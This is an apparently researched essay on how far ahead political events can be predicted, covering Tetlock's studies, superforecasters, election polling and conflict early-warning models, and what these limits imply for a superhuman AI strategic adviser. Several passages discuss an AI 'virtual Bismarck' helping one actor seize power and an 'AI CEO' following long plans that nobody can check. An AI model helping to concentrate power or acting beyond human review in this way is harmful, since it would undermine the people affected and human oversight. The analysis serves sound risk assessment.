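# Limits on predicting political events and what they mean for superhuman strategic advice

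## What is the claim that unpredictable politics limits strategic intelligence?

Political forecasting means estimating how likely a political event is, such as a government falling this year, an opposition party winning the next election, or a border dispute turning into a war. Intelligence services, insurers and aid agencies all make or buy such estimates, and political scientists have spent decades trying to improve them. Some events are much easier to predict than others. It is usually easy to name next month's prime minister, but the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised most of the people whose job was to monitor the country.

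Long before AI became a common worry, students of war argued about how much of that difficulty comes from the forecasters and how much from politics itself. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2000) examined ten sceptical arguments that war is too complex and uncertain for strategy to be feasible. He answered each of them, but still rated the chances of carrying out any particular strategy as weak at best, and then described some situations in which strategy can work.

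In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that if progress continues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes, among other dangers, a "virtual Bismarck", named after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany. This is an AI system that advises a country, a group or one person on geopolitical strategy, and so might help them seize power. One reply is that politics is too unpredictable for a virtual Bismarck to be much better than the real one.

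### The argument in premises

Different writers have made different parts of this reply. Put together, it goes like this:

1. To choose a good strategy, a planner needs forecasts of what each available action will cause.
2. Political forecasts lose accuracy quickly as the forecast horizon grows, that is, the time between making the forecast and the outcome.
3. Part of that loss is irreducible. No forecaster, however intelligent, could avoid it with information that is physically obtainable.
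4. So past some fairly short horizon, extra intelligence stops improving the forecasts, and with them the strategy.

The forecasts in premise 1 are conditional, meaning they are about what will happen if someone takes a particular action. An adviser who knows only that war is likely has no advice to give. To give useful advice, the adviser has to compare the chance of war if the government signs a treaty with the chance if it refuses.

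The computer scientist Curry Guinn comes close to making the whole argument in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020). Guinn defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future, anticipate how one's own actions would change it, and choose the actions that serve one's goals. On that definition, intelligence is useful only through prediction. Guinn then uses a one-line toy equation to illustrate chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state of a deterministic system grow exponentially. Measuring the starting value a million times more precisely extended the forecast horizon from 49 seconds to 74, or about four seconds for each extra decimal place. Guinn lists economics and population dynamics among the things that can behave chaotically, but does not model any political system.

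Amodei accepts a good part of this argument. His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much being smarter helps with a given task. He lists "intrinsic complexity" as one limit on those returns, since even an incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people and computers can now. The dispute is therefore about whether political strategy is one of the tasks where greater intelligence soon stops helping.

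### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the central claim that, in long-term strategy generally, returns to "information-processing skills" diminish as the horizon lengthens. They grant that future AI may far outperform people in many fields, but deny that this superiority carries over in full to plans that unfold over years and involve many people.

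Barak and Edelman illustrate the claim with a sketch. At short horizons, a sophisticated forecaster beats a crude one by a wide margin. As the horizon grows, the error rises for both until it levels off at what a simple rule of thumb would achieve, and sophistication no longer helps. Weather forecasting follows this pattern, and they think macroeconomic forecasting does too. They also borrow advice from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, who tells forecasters to work in the "Goldilocks zone" between questions that a rule of thumb can settle and questions that nobody can. They call the sketch a cartoon and plot no data on political events. Their argument requires only that societies be sensitive to starting conditions, and they don't say that real societies meet the formal definition of chaos.

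Barak and Edelman contrast two uses of AI in running a company. An "AI advisor" simulates a decision and explains how it would affect a measure that people understand, such as market share, and a human leader then decides. An "AI CEO" follows a long strategy that nobody can check step by step, much as a chess engine may give up its queen for reasons that depend on an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. They think the advisor could plausibly be useful. They see little or no evidence for the AI CEO's "three-dimensional chess", and argue that planning so many moves ahead is much less useful in a world full of surprises.

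Their one piece of data on leadership comes from Swedish army entrance tests. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. But members of parliament scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, mayors 0.6 and the heads of the largest firms 0.85, compared with 1.2 for doctors and 0.9 for lawyers and judges.

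This evidence is weak. The gap between lawyers and the heads of large firms is tiny, and voters and company boards select for much besides test scores. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts argue similarly in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that the Swedish pattern would appear anyway if leaders also need charisma and charisma trades off against intelligence. Human test scores also cover a narrow range, so they cannot show how useful an ability far outside it would be.

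Heninger and Johnson reach a milder conclusion. Their *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) points out that a superintelligence could have little room to outperform people either because a task is so easy that people already do it perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. Chaos creates tasks of the hard kind, such as planning several bounces ahead in pinball. But they add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, and that it is hardest to prove anything about the messy systems people care about most. On Barak and Edelman's reasoning, AI Impacts concludes that the gap in skill between AI and people may be smaller than one would expect, but this does not imply that the gap is close to zero.

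### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to score a forecast

The claim depends on the difference between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Suppose a president has secretly decided to dismiss the cabinet next week. Outsiders are unsure what will happen, but a well-placed source could tell them, so their uncertainty is reducible. Now suppose that next year's election will be decided by a scandal that has not happened yet, set off by a chance meeting between two people who have not met. Some of the uncertainty about the result is irreducible, because it would remain even for a forecaster with all physically obtainable information. Statisticians call reducible uncertainty epistemic and irreducible uncertainty aleatoric.

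The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

In a hypothetical example, three forecasters estimate the chance that each of ten shaky coalition governments will fall within a year. The base rate is 40%, the share that fell in comparable past cases, and four of these ten also fall. Ana gives 40% for every government. Bram and Cleo split the governments into the same weaker five and stronger five, but Cleo is much more confident in that split.

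| Forecaster | Weaker five (three fall) | Stronger five (one falls) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Bram | 60% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Cleo | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |

Ana and Bram are both perfectly calibrated. Events they give a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, and the same holds for their 20% and 60% forecasts. Bram scores better because of resolution, the skill of giving different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Cleo has the same resolution as Bram but loses the benefit through overconfidence. A 90% forecast that the government will fall gets a penalty of 0.01 if it falls and 0.81 if it survives, and two such misses are enough to leave Cleo with the same score as somebody who says 50% every time.

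The example also shows what a limit on accuracy would look like. Suppose the real chances, given everything anyone could find out, were 60% for each of the weaker governments and 20% for each of the stronger ones. Then no intelligence could expect to score better than Bram's 0.20. If Barak and Edelman are right, even the best forecaster's score would move back towards Ana's 0.24 over a ten-year horizon. But if a few phone calls to the right people would have revealed which three of the five weaker governments were doomed, Bram was far from the limit. His score is 0.20 in both cases, so nobody can tell from the score alone which case they are in.

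### Three ceilings

People who argue about the limits of strategic intelligence often conflate limits on forecasting accuracy, on what planning can achieve, and on the advantage one side can gain over a rival, though one of these limits may be much tighter than another.

If a planner makes a series of even-odds choices, gaining 1 for each right choice and losing 1 for each wrong one, guessing gains nothing on average. Being right 60% of the time gains an average of 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2 per choice, and being right with probability *p* gains 2*p* - 1. At 65% the average gain is 0.3, so five more percentage points of accuracy raise the planner's gains by half. A small improvement in forecasting accuracy can therefore matter a good deal to someone acting on the forecasts.

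Extra accuracy can also be worth nothing. Suppose a foreign ministry may cultivate the opposition in any of the ten countries, gaining 1 point if the government falls and losing 1 if it survives. Using Ana's forecasts, the ministry makes no attempts, because a 40% chance of success gives an expected loss. Using Bram's, it makes an attempt in each of the five weaker countries, succeeds in three, and gains an average of 0.2 points per attempt. Cleo's forecasts lead to the same attempts and the same gain, despite having the worst Brier score of the three. If a failed attempt instead loses 3 points, an attempt is worth making only when the chance of success is above 75%. The ministry then makes no attempts using Bram's forecasts, but using Cleo's it still makes all five and loses an average of 0.6 points per attempt. The value of a forecast therefore depends on which decisions it changes and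 on the stakes.

If nobody could be right more than 65% of the time, no intelligence could earn more than 0.3 per choice in that first game. This limit holds only while the game stays fixed. Planners can sometimes do better without predicting more accurately, by choosing a different game, hedging, or waiting and correcting course. Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee a better result, since a party leader may foresee a landslide defeat perfectly and have no way to prevent it.

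An adviser's advantage over a rival depends on how accurate the rival is. Two advisers who are both right 65% of the time have no edge over each other, however clever they are. Against a rival who is right 60% of the time, the better adviser earns an extra 0.1 per choice, and in some contests a small difference decides nearly everything. Guinn thinks superintelligent machines would be only modestly better than people at prediction, but still warns that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds ahead of its competitors could dominate trading. Guinn also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games.

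### What the argument needs

Supporting premise 2 requires measuring how fast forecast accuracy falls on real political questions, at the horizons strategists work with. That rate may well differ between elections, wars and coups, and it can't be inferred from how fast weather forecasts lose accuracy.

Premise 3 is harder to support, because defenders of the argument have to show that the plateau in today's scores comes from politics and would survive much better data and reasoning. Weather forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they go, yet Barak and Edelman themselves note how much technology has improved them. The data might get a lot better. Amodei also fears AI surveillance that reads and makes sense of all the world's electronic communications, which would give an adviser information that no political forecaster has today.

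The conclusion that extra intelligence will soon stop helping also requires that people already be close to the limit of how well political events can be predicted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they are. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

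Few people argue for premise 1. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, stated it in its starkest form, that an agent has no control beyond its ability to predict. Another replied that machines could steer many outcomes more subtly than people can. A limit on long-range prediction matters much less if planners can achieve a lot with short-term forecasts and frequent correction.

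Finally, the claim requires that a low ceiling on accuracy also lower the other two ceilings. Whether it lowers the ceiling on advantage over a rival depends on who the rival is. Barak and Edelman compare an AI that pursues its own long-term plans with people who have powerful AI tools. Amodei's worst case is a single actor with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" facing opponents who have nothing comparable.

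## How far ahead can people predict political events?

Few people have measured how fast political forecasts lose accuracy, because it requires collecting probabilities on precise questions, waiting years for the answers and then scoring them. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a report from the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, found no study of varied forecasts at least ten years ahead that was free of serious flaws. Old forecasts were often too vague to mark right or wrong, and they rarely came with a probability. The nearest thing to a good test was the work of Philip Tetlock, who began scoring political forecasts in the 1980s.

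### Expert Political Judgment

For the first large study, Tetlock recruited 284 people who analysed political and economic trends for a living and collected about 29,000 predictions (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). He published the results as a book in 2005. The 2017 edition, *Expert Political Judgment*, compares the experts with well-informed laypeople and with simple extrapolation from current trends.

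A typical question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided the probability among them. One question asked whether the largest party in a country's legislature would lose that position, keep it or strengthen it after the next election. Another asked whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Tetlock asked each expert roughly seventeen such questions about each of four countries, two inside the expert's specialism and two outside it, so the same people served as specialists and as well-read amateurs.

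The questions concerned events one to 25 years ahead, but few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates by 2005. Tetlock therefore grouped the forecasts into short-term (one or two years) and long-term (mostly three to five years) and pooled the scores within each group. The table converts the scores that Open Philanthropy took from the book into rough percentages, using Tetlock's guide to interpreting the scores.

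| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Specialists, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Outside their field, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Outside their field, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

Specialists foresaw little of what happened even a year or two ahead, and only slightly less three to five years ahead. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* repeats this line as a warning about longer forecasts. Accuracy did decline, but by less than the phrase suggests, because the forecasts started fairly close to chance.

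The study is best known for the joke that the average expert was "roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee". Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner’s Superforecasting* attributes this wording to Tetlock's own later book with the journalist Dan Gardner. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the study showed experts struggling to beat people from other fields, and having trouble beating base-rate extrapolation on leadership turnover, policy changes and economic indicators. Base-rate extrapolation is much harder to beat than random guessing, because anyone who predicts that most governments will survive the year will usually be right. Tetlock and his colleagues deny that the study showed political expertise to be worthless, which is what many readers concluded.

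The average also mixes two groups of experts, one that did no better than random guessing and one that beat it by a modest margin. Random guessers had a large advantage, because the questionnaire's three options already covered the plausible outcomes. Collins notes in *Expert Political judgment* that Berkeley undergraduates did worse than the experts. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use his book as a reason for ignoring experts on Brexit.

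Much of the error in this study was reducible, so these experts had not reached a ceiling on predictive accuracy. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of the events they considered certain didn't. They could have improved their scores by being less confident. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, reports that formal statistical models did far better than the experts. Some experts were also much better than others at changing their minds. Tetlock called those who drew on many small ideas "foxes" and those who applied one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs". When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

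### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, and they had no prizes to compete for and little timely feedback. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a tournament to test whether people could do better under good conditions. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions that IARPA chose. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

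*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, in which 743 regular volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. They predicted, for example, whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on 31 January 2012 and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April of that year. The questions stayed open for 109 days on average and at most 418, so the project provides evidence about forecasting months ahead rather than decades.

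The volunteers did much better than chance. Their average Brier score was 0.30, against 0.53 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every answer, so on yes-or-no questions their score is double the version that counts the error for only one answer, and a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5. On 75% of days the volunteers' forecasts favoured the outcome that happened, against 47% for guessing.

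The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training in avoiding common errors improved accuracy by about 10%, and that teams and prediction markets improved it by roughly another 10%. Better ways of combining forecasts improved accuracy by about 35% over a plain average.

Each year the organisers also put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, in elite teams. The superforecasters did not fall back towards the average, although some experts whom the organisers consulted had expected the lucky winners to do so. In the second year, five teams of twelve beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts. Among ordinary volunteers, Mellers and colleagues picked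 out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the gap between the two groups lasted for the rest of the two years.

Some people repeatedly predict political events more accurately than others, which would not happen if accuracy were a matter of luck. Their success means that some of what everyone else treated as unpredictable could be predicted from public information.

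Intelligence helped only modestly. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a standard test of abstract reasoning was 0.23, about the same as for political knowledge and smaller than the 0.30 for working in a team. It fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some of the difference. Like the Swedish test scores, these correlations come from within the human range, so they are little evidence about abilities far above it, even though they seem to support the view that more intelligence soon stops improving political forecasts.

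### Accuracy as the outcome approaches

Forecasts in the project improved as events drew nearer. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed nearly half a million forecasts made over three years and found that confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate as information came in. Overconfidence averaged only 3%, and 1% among people who had both training and a team. The volunteers' confidence therefore mostly matched their accuracy, unlike that of the experts in the earlier study.

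Regular forecasters improved more than superforecasters as a question's closing date approached. Open Philanthropy reproduces an unpublished chart from the project that measures accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters scored roughly 0.5. Superforecasters scored well above 0.5 at that point, and about the same 125 days before closing. In the last few days, both groups were almost always right.

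Karvetski (2021) found similar results in *Superforecasters*, which compared same-day forecasts on 108 questions that had appeared on both a private platform for superforecasters and a public website. On the doubled scale, the superforecasters' average error was 0.166 and the public's was 0.259. Superforecasters were about as accurate a month before the outcome as the public was on the final day. The public's error 30 days before the outcome was larger than the superforecasters' error at any point up to 300 days before it.

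Karvetski worked for the company that sells the superforecasters' predictions. The comparison group was also easy to beat, because the average public forecaster answered fewer than three of the 108 questions and made fewer than three forecasts on each of those. The gap therefore measures how much talent and effort improve on casual guessing, and a more serious comparison group would presumably narrow it. The comparison predates AI forecasters and includes only humans.

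These curves are also hard to read as rates of decay. A question closes as soon as the event happens, so researchers can count back from the closing date only once they know the answer. Questions that were still open 300 days before closing are also different from those that opened and closed within a month. A flat stretch between 375 and 125 days could mean that superforecasters predict events a year ahead nearly as well as four months ahead. It could also mean that little useful news arrives until the final months, and that until then the best forecasters rely on base rates and slow-moving facts. The second reading would fit Barak and Edelman's sketch, in which accuracy levels off at what a rule of thumb can achieve, except that here the plateau was well above ordinary forecasters' accuracy.

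### Forecasts over 25 years

The longest record comes from a side project of the original study. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also asked where borders would change or regions would break away. The questions were an afterthought because hardly anyone expected forecasters to show skill 25 years out. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last forecasts came due in 2022.

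The researchers counted people who worked professionally on nuclear proliferation as specialists in it, four in 1988 and eleven in 1997. They counted nine people as specialists on borders in 1997. The table gives Brier scores on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage over the humans because it assigns every country the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known at the time.

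| Topic and horizon | Cases with a change | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

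Across all three periods, proliferation specialists had an average error of 0.034 on proliferation questions, compared with 0.057 for the others. On border questions, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each added year increased error about 2.5 times as much on borders as on proliferation.

Between 5 and 25 years, the rule's error in the base-rate column rose by 0.08 on both topics, so the accumulation of border changes over time can't alone explain the faster growth in human error on borders. The proliferation specialists' error rose by only 0.03, so they kept most of their insight. On borders, the humans' error rose by 0.09, and their advantage over the base rate shrank from about a third at 5 and 10 years to about a tenth at 25.

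Even so, the forecasters did better than chance. In a follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues calculated AUC for both topics. AUC measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and guessing scores 0.5. As the horizon grew from 5 to 25 years, AUC on proliferation fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for other forecasters. On borders, it fell steeply, from 0.86 to 0.75, but stayed far above 0.5.

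The specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did test weapons, average chances of 71% to 75% over 25 years, while the other forecasters gave them just over 50%. The specialists also gave Taiwan a 1% chance and Japan 5%, compared with 7% and 10% from the others. They were far off on Iran, which they gave a 52% chance. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

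These results come from a small, hurried study. The proliferation result depends on three countries, two of which count twice because forecasters considered them in both years. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10%, and since most of the events were unlikely, 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics where change is slow to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They present the result as proof that long-range forecasting skill can exist, and warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from it.

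The scores also depend on which events happened, so a forecaster's record on rare catastrophes can look excellent until one occurs. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, the specialists kept their lead. But specialists had put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, against 13% among the others, and they scored better because nobody did. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73.

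The study also lacks the conditional forecasts that planners need, as the political scientist Paul Poast objected. Tetlock did not ask, for example, how sanctions or threats would change Iran's chance of getting nuclear weapons. The Good Judgment Project did ask a few conditional questions, such as whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee added none. But only one of the two conditions comes true, so researchers can never score the other half of the forecast.

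### Elections

Elections are hard to predict far ahead, even though they have fixed dates and plenty of data. According to Open Philanthropy, for example, probably nobody can predict better than chance which party will hold a majority two elections from now. In established democracies, control changes hands regularly, and the issues, and often the candidates, of the election after next haven't emerged yet.

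Polls help predict elections only late in the cycle. In July 1988, a poll put Michael Dukakis 17 points ahead of George H. W. Bush. Bush won that November by almost eight, so less than four months before the vote the poll was about 25 points away from the final margin. The example is extreme, and the poll was taken just after the Democratic convention, but it shows how much can change over one campaign. Approval ratings from earlier in the cycle can mislead too. In early 1991, after the Gulf War, nearly 90% of Americans approved of President Bush, and he lost the election twenty months later.

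A poll can miss the result because it measures current opinion badly or because opinion later changes. The error from changing opinion shrinks to nothing as the vote approaches, but measurement error remains because pollsters may still reach the wrong mix of people or misjudge who will turn out. In 2020 the final averages put Joe Biden about eight points ahead nationally, and the real margin was 4.5. Better polling might have fixed that error, which waiting longer would not have done.

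The same lead therefore gives a very different chance of winning depending on how far away the election is. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 points, and the final margin follows a bell curve centered on the polls. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 12 points a year out, the leader has a 63% chance of winning. If it is 4 points on election eve, the chance is 84%. These error sizes are illustrative, but they show why a close race a year away is nearly a coin toss even for a forecaster with perfect polls. By contrast, the winner of a safe seat or a rigged election may be obvious years ahead.

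That leaves early forecasters with the state of the economy and the record of the party in power. Both can change before anyone votes.

### Which questions stay predictable

Slow change alone doesn't make events predictable, since borders also change slowly but are hard to forecast. Commenting on the 25-year study, the political scientist Daniel Treisman proposed that predictability depends on "causal regularity", or how consistently the same causes produce the same kind of event. Building a nuclear bomb requires particular technology, a government that wants it badly enough and outside pressure that fails to stop it. Tetlock and colleagues think a short checklist of such conditions might even turn newcomers into competent forecasters of proliferation. Border changes come about in too many different ways for such a checklist to work, so understanding Quebec helps little in forecasting Eritrea.

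The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future when the causes are regular but slow. Treisman gives the example of economic development, whose effect on whether countries become democratic is easier to forecast over the long term than the short term.

The width of the time window also matters. To say in 1997 that North Korea would probably test a weapon by 2022, a forecaster had to know the country's aims and abilities. Predicting whether it would test one in the first three months of 2012 required knowing what a few officials were about to decide. A forecaster may therefore be sure that an event will happen within 25 years but have only a base rate for whether it will happen in a particular three-month period.

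The questions people can answer a decade or more ahead are mostly about which countries face a risk, when the time window is wide and the causes change slowly. The best forecasters can also say something useful about specific political events up to about a year ahead. People can usually predict the winner of a close election, the month a leader will lose power or the next development in a crisis only weeks or months ahead, if at all.

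Forecasts can be right about slow-moving causes and still miss the events that matter most. In 1919 John Maynard Keynes warned that the peace terms imposed on Germany would breed resentment and a desire for revenge. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody that year could have foreseen the rise of the Nazi Party or the policy of appeasement, and many critics of the peace terms may later have favoured appeasing Hitler.

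## How well do machine-learning systems foresee civil war and instability?

In Tetlock's first study, formal statistical models did far better than the experts. Governments and aid agencies now use such models as early-warning systems to estimate the risk of conflict or instability in a given place and period. Because these systems apply the same rule to every country every month, they produce enough forecasts for researchers to measure their accuracy in detail.

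### How an early-warning system works

The designers first choose a unit of analysis, such as one country in one month, and then a target for the system to predict. The target may be a yes-or-no event, such as fighting breaking out after a period of peace, or a number, such as how many people will die in battle. The inputs can be any data that might help and is available for every unit, including past violence, income, the type of government and the news.

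In training, a computer searches past records for a rule that links the inputs in one period to the target in a later one. A flexible enough rule can fit the past perfectly and still fail on new cases, so researchers also need an out-of-sample test, which uses cases left out of the training. The fairest version of this test moves forward through time. For example, researchers train the model on all the data through January 2005 and forecast February, then add February's events to the training data and forecast March, and so on for years.

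### The Political Instability Task Force

The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, built one of the best-known early models. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) tried to predict two years ahead which stable countries would suffer a civil war, a genocide, or the sudden collapse of the state or of democracy. They counted 141 such episodes from 1955 to 2003. An episode began in only about 2% of the country-years they examined.

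Because instability is rare, the researchers used a method from medicine, in which heart-attack patients are compared with similar people who stayed healthy. They matched each country that became unstable with three from the same region that stayed stable, and compared their situations two years before the trouble began. After testing many variables, they kept four: the type of government, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority. The type of government mattered most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies with bitter factional politics as in full autocracies.

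Goldstone and colleagues' model classified about 80% of both the unstable and the stable cases correctly. Accuracy fell only to 75% when the data came from four years before the outcome instead of two, which makes sense because inputs such as infant mortality and type of government usually change little in two years. For the same reason, the model is of little use for predicting when instability will begin. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth would become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten.

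In a forward-moving test on 1995 to 2004, 18 of the 21 new episodes of instability occurred in countries that the model placed in the riskiest fifth. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model's accuracy peaked in those same years and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings in autocracies explained only part of the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. The paper concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

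Hindsight may also have helped the model in the test years. Goldstone and colleagues calculated each year's forecasts from earlier data only, but they had chosen their four variables using records up to 2003, so an analyst in 1994 would not have known which four to pick.

This is a mild form of data leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into the building of the model. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, found more serious leakage in all four papers they re-examined. These papers had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil war much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Some of the leakage occurred because researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together. Once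 Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

### The hard problem

Newer systems update monthly and use far more data. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts battle deaths up to three years ahead. It makes forecasts for countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. ConflictForecast, created by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, relies heavily on newspapers.

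In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) start from the fact that violence tends to return to the same places. They count any month with a battle death as conflict. Just after fighting stops, the chance that it restarts is close to 40%, and almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the last conflict. In countries that have been peaceful for ten years, the monthly risk is only about 0.2%. They call predicting outbreaks in these countries the hard problem.

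They tested three versions of their model on one-month-ahead forecasts from 2005 to 2020. The table gives each version's AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1.

| Inputs | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after ten peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Past violence predicts outbreaks very well overall, but it is little better than guessing in the hard cases, where there has been no recent violence. An overall score of 0.92 can therefore come almost entirely from forecasting that recent wars will resume, which most policymakers could have predicted themselves.

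The news model still works in the hard cases. An algorithm sorts the words of more than four million articles into 30 topics, and the model uses each topic's share of a country's coverage. Before outbreaks in long-peaceful countries, terrorism's share of coverage is almost twice its usual level, while coverage of trade and the economy shrinks. The model with both inputs still scored 0.73 in hard cases when forecasting a year ahead. There are few hard cases, so the one-month score of 0.79 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.86).

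Mueller and Rauh also tried adding data on political institutions, child mortality, conflicts in neighbouring countries and the prices of 60 commodities, but none of these consistently improved the forecasts. Many standard statistics also arrive years late and are often revised later, so a test that uses the revised figures gives the model information nobody had at the time.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

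Unlike AUC, the share of warnings that prove correct depends on how rare the event is. Mueller and Rauh's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* (2016) considered wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which begin in roughly 2% of country-years. An earlier version of their news model could predict almost 90% of these wars a year ahead if it also raised false alarms in 20% of the cases where no war began.

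Out of 1,000 country-years, 20 would see a civil war begin and 980 would not. The model would catch 18 of the 20 wars, and it would also give 196 false alarms (20% of 980). Only 18 of its 214 warnings would be right:

18 / (18 + 196) = 8.4%

That is about twelve warnings for every war. The Task Force model had a similar rate when tested on 1995 to 2004. The fifth it rated riskiest contained 18 country-years that led to instability and 233 that did not, so about 7% of its warnings were right.

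To make half its warnings right without missing more wars, the model would have to cut its false alarms from 196 to 18, a false-alarm rate below 2%. Warnings are even less reliable for the hard problem, which is predicting outbreaks in countries that have long been peaceful. Suppose a model catches 70% of these outbreaks and raises false alarms in 27% of the months without one, which is consistent with an AUC of about 0.79. If outbreaks occur in 0.2% of months, only about one warning in 190 would be right.

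A warning that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the 1,000-case example, a warning raises the estimated chance of war from 2% to 8.4%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.25%. After a warning, a precaution that always prevented the war would be worth taking if it cost less than about a twelfth as much as the war. Stockpiling food might meet that condition when sending an army would not. Similarly, in Mueller and Rauh's decision model, governments should intervene in fewer places when forecasts are less precise or interventions work less well.

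The false alarms also do not show that the model estimated the risk badly. If each of the 214 cases had an 8.4% chance of war, a perfectly calibrated forecast would be about 18 wars.

### Complex models against simple rules

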